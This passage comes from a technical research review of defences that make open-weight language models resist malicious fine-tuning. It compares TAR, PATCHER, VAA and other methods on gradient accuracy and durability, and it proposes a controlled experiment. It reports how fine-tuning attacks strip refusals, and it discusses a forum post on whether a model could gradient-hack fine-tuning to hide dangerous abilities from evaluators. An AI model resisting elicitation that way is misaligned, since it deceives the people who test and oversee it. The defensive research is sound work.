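In the x direction of the worked example, gradient descent moves x from 1 to 0.0375, a distance of 0.9625. An attacker who can move x by at most 0.9625 would end at the same point with the same loss. If the defender shifts the starting point to 1.01, x ends 0.01 higher under the attacker with the fixed limit. It ends only 0.0004 higher under gradient descent, which meets a steeper slope and takes longer steps. The gradient at the attacked weights, 0.0375, is therefore the exact gradient of post-attack loss with respect to the starting point for the attacker with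 the fixed limit, but for gradient descent the correct value is 0.0014.

When gradients are steady, Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate η per step, regardless of the gradient's size, so a small shift in the starting weights passes through the attack almost unchanged. With small batches, however, random variation may dominate the average of squared gradients that Adam uses to scale its steps. The defender's change to the starting weights then barely affects that average, and Adam behaves like gradient descent with a separate learning rate for each weight.

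A defender can assume a fixed limit on how far an attack moves the weights, as in sharpness-aware unlearning, so that they stay near their starting point, but a real attacker need not respect that limit. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* drops the limit because fine-tuning all of a model's weights can move them far from where they started.

Another option is to charge the attacker for distance. Mishchenko, Hanzely and Richtárik (2023), in *Convergence of First-Order Algorithms for Meta-Learning with Moreau Envelopes*, study the objective

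M(θ) = the minimum of L_att(φ) + (λ/2)|φ − θ|² over φ.

The objective M uses the same tied attack but includes its penalty. Its gradient is exactly ∇L_att at the attacked weights, with no Jacobian, provided that L_att is convex or λ is larger than the greatest curvature of L_att. Evaluating ∇L_att after a single ordinary gradient step with learning rate 1/λ gives nearly the same result. The relative error is at most the square of the ratio of the greatest curvature to λ, which is 1% when that ratio is a tenth. First-order MAML, which researchers had treated as a rough approximation to MAML, is therefore a good approximation to gradient descent on M.

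For a defender, though, M is a questionable goal, because it rewards forcing the attacker to move the parameters far even if the attack still succeeds. In the worked example with λ = 0.3125, the gradient of M is (0.238, 0.0097), which is 79° from the exact meta-gradient. It points almost entirely along x, the direction in which the attack is most successful.

### What a quadratic leaves out

The curvature of a quadratic is the same everywhere, so the defender in the worked example can only choose where the attack starts. In a real model, moving the weights also changes the curvature the attacker meets. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses this for defence by adding terms to the training loss that control the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Gradient descent slows down as this ratio rises. In the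 worked example the ratio is fixed at 100, so the example describes the errors in a single update better than it describes what many updates could achieve.

Curvature also changes during training. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, found that it kept rising during the training of the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open language model. They also found that fine-tuning can move a model out of the low-loss region found in pre-training, which improved scores on maths problems but was worse for general knowledge than staying in the region. A quadratic fitted at the released weights is of little use for predicting the loss after an attack that leaves this region.

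The exponential growth in directions of negative curvature is the least realistic part of the example. Cai and colleagues found negative curvature throughout every pre-training run they examined, usually less than a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature. A quadratic with any negative curvature diverges at every learning rate, yet these runs were stable. The 23-fold amplification in the table assumes that the curvature stays negative for all 64 steps, which may not hold in a real attack.

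Finally, the right curvatures are hard to find for a large model. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes computing the full set of curvatures as infeasible for models with billions of parameters, and estimates the largest one by perturbing the weights. On a 14-million-parameter model, this estimate closely followed the true value. Kalra and colleagues search for the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss, which takes five or six forward passes. Both methods produce a single number, but the 67° angle in the example depends on the difference between two curvatures and on how much of the defender's gradient lies along each.

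## How much the gradient error matters for resistance

A first-order update can point 67 degrees away from the exact meta-gradient, as in the two-weight example, and still lead to a resistant model. Gradient error limits resistance only if three claims are all true:

- Some weights resist fine-tuning at an acceptable cost in capability.
- Training with an accurate meta-gradient would reach such weights.
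- Training with an approximate meta-gradient ends up somewhere worse.

If no weights can resist the attack, a more accurate gradient won't help. If such weights exist but following an accurate gradient doesn't lead to them, the defender needs a different kind of search. If an approximate gradient leads to them too, the extra accuracy wastes compute.

The forum post *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* uses TAR as evidence on whether a model could hide dangerous abilities from evaluators by resisting the fine-tuning meant to bring them out. TAR's developers try to create such resistance on purpose, with full control over the data and the optimiser, yet several hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo it. This could mean either that no resistant weights exist or that TAR cannot find them. The post argues only for the second explanation, and that a model with fewer tools than TAR's developers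 would also struggle to find such weights.

TAR could fail to find resistant weights for many reasons, including its loss, the choice of simulated attacks, the number of updates and the gradient. TAR replaces the attack Jacobian with the identity, so it does not follow the gradient of its own objective, although the post describes it as directly optimising the weights for resistance. If that substitution causes the failure, the failure is weak evidence about how hard resistant weights are to find. The post does acknowledge that current methods may not be very good.

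### What resistant weights cost

No weights can resist an attacker with unlimited data and compute, because such an attacker can overwrite them completely. The important question is whether a model that people still want to use can resist tampering for as many steps as an attacker's budget allows.

Readers of the forum post disagree about how far fine-tuning can undo earlier training. One suggests that gradient descent approximates Bayesian learning, in which the right counter-evidence can reverse any change, but admits that this is only an intuition. Another replies that gradient descent with momentum behaves like a physical system losing energy to friction, and may not be reversible. Even a fully reversible process could take more steps than an attacker can pay for.

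For dangerous knowledge, resistant weights seem to exist. The post cites *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which filtered hazardous text out of the pre-training data, and says its resistance lasts much longer. But those weights come from a separate pre-training run. They may be far from the weights of any model that has already learned the material, so they don't show that a defence like TAR could reach similar weights by adjusting a finished model. They are also weak evidence about refusals, which have to hold in a model that can do what the user asks.

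In tests by Zloczower and colleagues, the most durable refusals came from VAA, a defence that trains refusals under small weight changes and focuses more on the examples the model handles worst. On Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, harmfulness never rose above 0.069 on the 0-to-1 StrongREJECT scale at any of three learning rates. But VAA lowered the model's score on a mix of four capability tests from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness under VAA peaked at 0.363 at the highest learning rate, and capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255 during the attack.

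TAR's price depends on how hard the defender pushes. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the weight on the post-attack loss in their biosecurity model:

| Weight on post-attack loss | General knowledge before attack (%) | Biosecurity after attack, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 |
| 1 | 62.5 | 39.9 |
| 4 | 54.7 | 35.2 |

With a weight of 1, TAR lowered accuracy on hazardous knowledge by about 31 points and on general knowledge by 4.8 points. Raising the weight to 4 lowered them by a further 4.7 and 7.8 points, respectively. Across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, the final models lost an average of 10.6 points on general knowledge.

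Hossain and colleagues independently tested the released TAR model and found a larger loss of capability. On MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test with ten options per question, it scored 18%, compared with about 45% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Part of the gap came from answers without the required letter, but the score was still only 24% after a language model regraded the answers for content. TAR did make refusals more durable in their tests. After malicious attacks, the model still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. However, the worst attack still reached a harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 without the defence.

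Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on the developer. The results show that resistance over a few hundred steps is possible, so it is more useful to ask whether a better gradient estimate would reduce these drawbacks or make the resistance last longer.

### What an accurate gradient could reach

MLAC is still the best evidence for exact gradients. Attackers who started from its trained model did little better than they did from random weights. But that model was a classifier with four million parameters, so the result may not carry over to a language model with eight billion.

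Even an exact gradient can vanish or explode over a long attack, and it accounts only for the attacks that the defender simulates.

The starting point of training could also affect resistance, because gradient descent starts its search there. In TAR's biosecurity experiments, resistance was almost the same with and without the initial safeguard. Both runs used first-order gradients, so they don't show what exact gradients would have produced.

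### Where first-order training ends up

TAR's training curves are the most direct evidence on whether the first-order estimate leads to a worse result. TAR's entropy loss has a known best value, and training eventually brought the loss close to that value at every step of the simulated attacks. A more accurate gradient could therefore have improved the post-attack loss on those attacks very little.

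Adding simulated attacks that switch from harmless to hazardous text to the training set also had a large effect. Before the developers added them, two 500-step attacks of this kind raised biosecurity accuracy to an average of 58.7%. Afterwards the average was 29.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The estimator was the same both times, so its bias did not prevent training from finding weights that resist this attack once the developers had included it.

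Other ablations also support explanations besides gradient accuracy. TAR improved as its simulated attacks grew from 8 to 64 steps, even though its gradient estimate then omitted eight times as many factors. In MUDMAN, masking harmful updates mattered more than the simulated adversary.

Gradient error could still do harm, but this evidence suggests looking for the harm in capability. As in the earlier one-weight example, first-order training may sacrifice general ability for changes that the attack mostly undoes. TAR's results fit this pattern, with a nearly perfect post-attack loss and a large fall in general knowledge. They also fit simpler explanations, such as an entropy loss that affects ordinary biology as well as hazardous biology.

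TAR protected refusals much less well, but this could be due to too little training as easily as to a biased gradient. The refusal model received 100 updates with a weight of 0.1 on the post-attack loss, whereas the biosecurity model received 750 with a weight of 4.

### Tests of durability

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the defences TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise trains a model until its internal activations on harmful text resemble random noise. According to Zloczower and colleagues' summary, repeating the original attacks with new random seeds was enough to overturn the original conclusions, and so was changing the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt template or the data.

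Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed part of the criticism and traced it to two faults. The first was that their dataset for preserving general ability contained a lot of hazardous material, which left the model vulnerable to prompts even without fine-tuning. Retraining on cleaned data removed that weakness. The second was the software error described earlier, which had limited the tests to data orders used in training. With the error fixed, the attacker's loss stayed on a plateau for 500 steps in all five repeats of a longer attack, and then the runs diverged.

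This looks more like overfitting to the simulated attacks than the result of a wrong gradient. A seriously misleading gradient should also have weakened the model against the training orders, but TAR appeared to resist those well in the first release. However, the developers retrained the models while fixing the software, which confounds the comparison.

RepNoise failed the same re-examination, but it does not simulate an attack, so it has no meta-gradient to approximate. Its fragility must have a cause other than gradient error, and TAR may share that cause.

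In *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) also found that the same attack on TAR succeeded from some initialisations and failed from others. Averages hide this risk because an attacker can retry and needs only one success. If an attack works one time in five, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of at least one success.

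Zloczower and colleagues tested durability more broadly, in the 72 runs with six defences described earlier. Every run made the model more harmful, by between 0.022 and 0.520. Some models became more harmful without losing capability. With Vaccine, which trains the model to refuse while its internal activations are disturbed, Llama-2's harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 at the highest learning rate, while its capability rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

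Llama-3.1 gave the most uniform result. At the highest learning rate, the undefended model ended with a harmfulness of 0.528 and the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, although the defences compute their gradients in very different ways. Booster and CTRAP simulate one attack step and ignore part of its derivative. SDD uses ordinary supervised training, which has an exact gradient, to teach the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text.

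An exact gradient is therefore not enough when the objective is too weak. The tests cannot show how much an accurate gradient helps when the simulated attack is long, because none of the six defences tested, which do not include TAR or MLAC, simulates a long attack. Each run also used a single seed and the same attack dataset.

### PATCHER's comparison with other defences

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* reports the largest gap between defences that simulate attacks. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each method, attacked the resulting models with harmful examples from three sources, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests from AdvBench. One of those sources, BeaverTails, also supplied PATCHER's training data, though the attacks used separate examples.

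| Defence | BeaverTails attack (%) | PKU-SafeRLHF attack (%) | Toxic-DPO attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

PATCHER's lead over TAR probably does not come from a better gradient, although its developers justify the method with bounds on gradient error. Both methods compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it directly to the original weights. PATCHER also reuses each attack vector for 1,000 updates, which adds an error that TAR does not have. PATCHER's simulated attacks are longer, at 300 steps instead of 64, but when the real attack runs for 2,000 steps, this narrows the gap between simulated and real attack length by only 12%.

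The number of updates differs far more. To keep training budgets similar, the developers gave TAR 250 defender updates, while PATCHER made 15,000, sixty times as many. Training took 2.5 hours for TAR and 2.25 for PATCHER. PATCHER performed far better, even though each of its updates used an older attack vector.

The PATCHER experiments used TAR's official code with 64 attack steps and AdamW, as in the original, so the gap was not exaggerated by the weaker re-implementation that Hossain and colleagues point out. That version comes from the code for a defence called T-Vaccine and simulates only a single step of plain gradient descent.

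PATCHER's TAR baseline still differed from TAR's published recipe for refusals, with a weight of 4 on the post-attack loss instead of 0.1 and 250 updates instead of 100. The starting model may matter more. The published recipe starts with a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, whereas PATCHER's baseline started with a model trained to follow instructions but not trained for safety. PATCHER's description of the baseline mentions no separate safety training before TAR. TAR may therefore have had to teach refusals and make them durable within the same 250 updates, which would help explain why it did so much worse than ordinary safety training.

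Results on a larger model support this explanation. The developers ran out of memory when they tried to train TAR on Llama3-8B, so they tested the checkpoint released by Tamirisa and colleagues. The attack succeeded on 80.8% of AdvBench requests with this checkpoint, compared with 90.7% after ordinary safety training and 56.4% with PATCHER. TAR was thus about 10 points better than ordinary safety training, whereas it had been 35 points worse on the smaller model. On BeaverTails prompts, however, the released checkpoint was 16.5 points worse than ordinary safety training.

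The size of PATCHER's advantage also depends on the judge. The main results count an answer as harmful if the language model Qwen3-Max gives it the top score. When four other models rescored the BeaverTails attack, PATCHER's lead over ordinary safety training on AdvBench shrank from 38 points to between 5.5 and 9.2. Under these judges, the standard deviation of PATCHER's results across seeds was 5 to 8 points. PATCHER had the lowest attack success rate with every judge, so the ranking is more reliable than the margin. The rescoring did not include TAR.

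In PATCHER's row of the table, the training method and gradient estimator stay the same and only the attack data change. Attack success rises from 18.2% to 71.4%, and PATCHER's lead over ordinary safety training falls from 38 points to 5. Changing the attacker's loss function can remove the lead entirely. For one attack that weakened the model's refusals before the usual fine-tuning, attack success across three sets of prompts averaged 28.1% with PATCHER and 21.3% with ordinary safety training. It is not clear that a more accurate gradient for the original simulated attack would have helped in either case.

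### The missing experiment

None of the papers that introduced MLAC, SOPHON, TAR, Booster, MUDMAN and PATCHER appears to include an experiment that changes only the meta-gradient estimator, or to measure the angle between first-order and exact gradients on a language model. The SEAM paper comes closest by varying the accuracy of a finite difference, but SEAM's loss contains no simulated attack path.

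Such an experiment is feasible for a model with half a billion parameters. The weights and Adam's two running averages take about 6 gigabytes, so unrolling a 64-step attack with checkpointing every eighth step needs about 96 gigabytes for saved states. Two 80-gigabyte GPUs might be enough. At 1.5 billion parameters, the size of PATCHER's main test model, the saved states would take about 290 gigabytes and fit on an eight-GPU machine like the one used for TAR.

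The objective should stay fixed throughout. TAR's entropy loss is a good choice because its best possible value is known. The knowledge to protect could be a harmless subject such as a programming language, which avoids hazardous data and makes it possible to pre-train a comparison model without that subject. Every run would use the same 64-step AdamW attacks, the same loss for general ability and the same random seeds. Only the estimator would change:

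- the exact gradient from unrolling, checked by shifting the weights slightly and rerunning the attack;
- the first-order estimate;
- the first-order estimate, rescaled to the length of the exact gradient;
- truncated backpropagation through the last 32 steps;
- the exact gradient with random noise added until it is as far off in angle as the first-order estimate.

The rescaled estimate would show whether the error is mostly in the estimate's length, which a defender can correct by tuning. The noisy gradient would separate the effect of bias from that of inaccuracy in general, because random errors, unlike systematic ones, tend to cancel over many updates. For the noisy gradient to be at an angle of 67 degrees to the exact gradient, the noise would have to be about 2.4 times as long as the exact gradient.

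At regular intervals during training, the researchers would compute all the estimates at the same weights on the same attacks, and record each estimate's length, its angle to the exact gradient, and how much a small step along it improves the post-attack loss. They would also need to measure the angle between two exact gradients computed from different samples of attacks. If sampling alone makes exact gradients nearly perpendicular, the defender may gain more from averaging over more attacks than from unrolling each one.

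After training, researchers would attack each model with the simulated attacks, with new attacks of the same length, and with attacks of 500 and 2,000 steps at several learning rates. They should report both the average and the worst result over many seeds. They should also try several weights on the post-attack loss for each estimator, so that they can compare models of equal general ability. Otherwise, an estimator could seem to give more resistance just because it damaged the model more.

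The comparison should also account for compute. Unrolling with checkpointing runs each attack twice and adds a Hessian-vector product per step, so an update takes about four times as much compute as a first-order one. In the PATCHER experiments, 15,000 ordinary training steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model took an hour. At that speed, 750 exact updates would take about 13 hours, though code for second derivatives is usually slower. About 3,000 first-order updates could be made in the same time.

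Different results would point to different limits on resistance:

| Exact gradient compared with first-order, at equal general ability | Likely limit |
|---|---|
| Better against both simulated and new attacks | Gradient error |
| Better against simulated attacks only | The choice of simulated attacks |
| No better even against simulated attacks | Both reach equally good weights, or neither can find better ones |

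The comparison model would help to interpret the last result. It never learned the protected subject, so it should already resist short attacks, and its general ability shows roughly how much ability a model can keep while resisting them. If both estimators produce much weaker models than this one, better weights exist and neither gradient led to them. The researchers could also continue training the comparison model with each estimator. If it stays resistant under exact updates but loses resistance or general ability under first-order updates, the approximation is leading training away from good weights.
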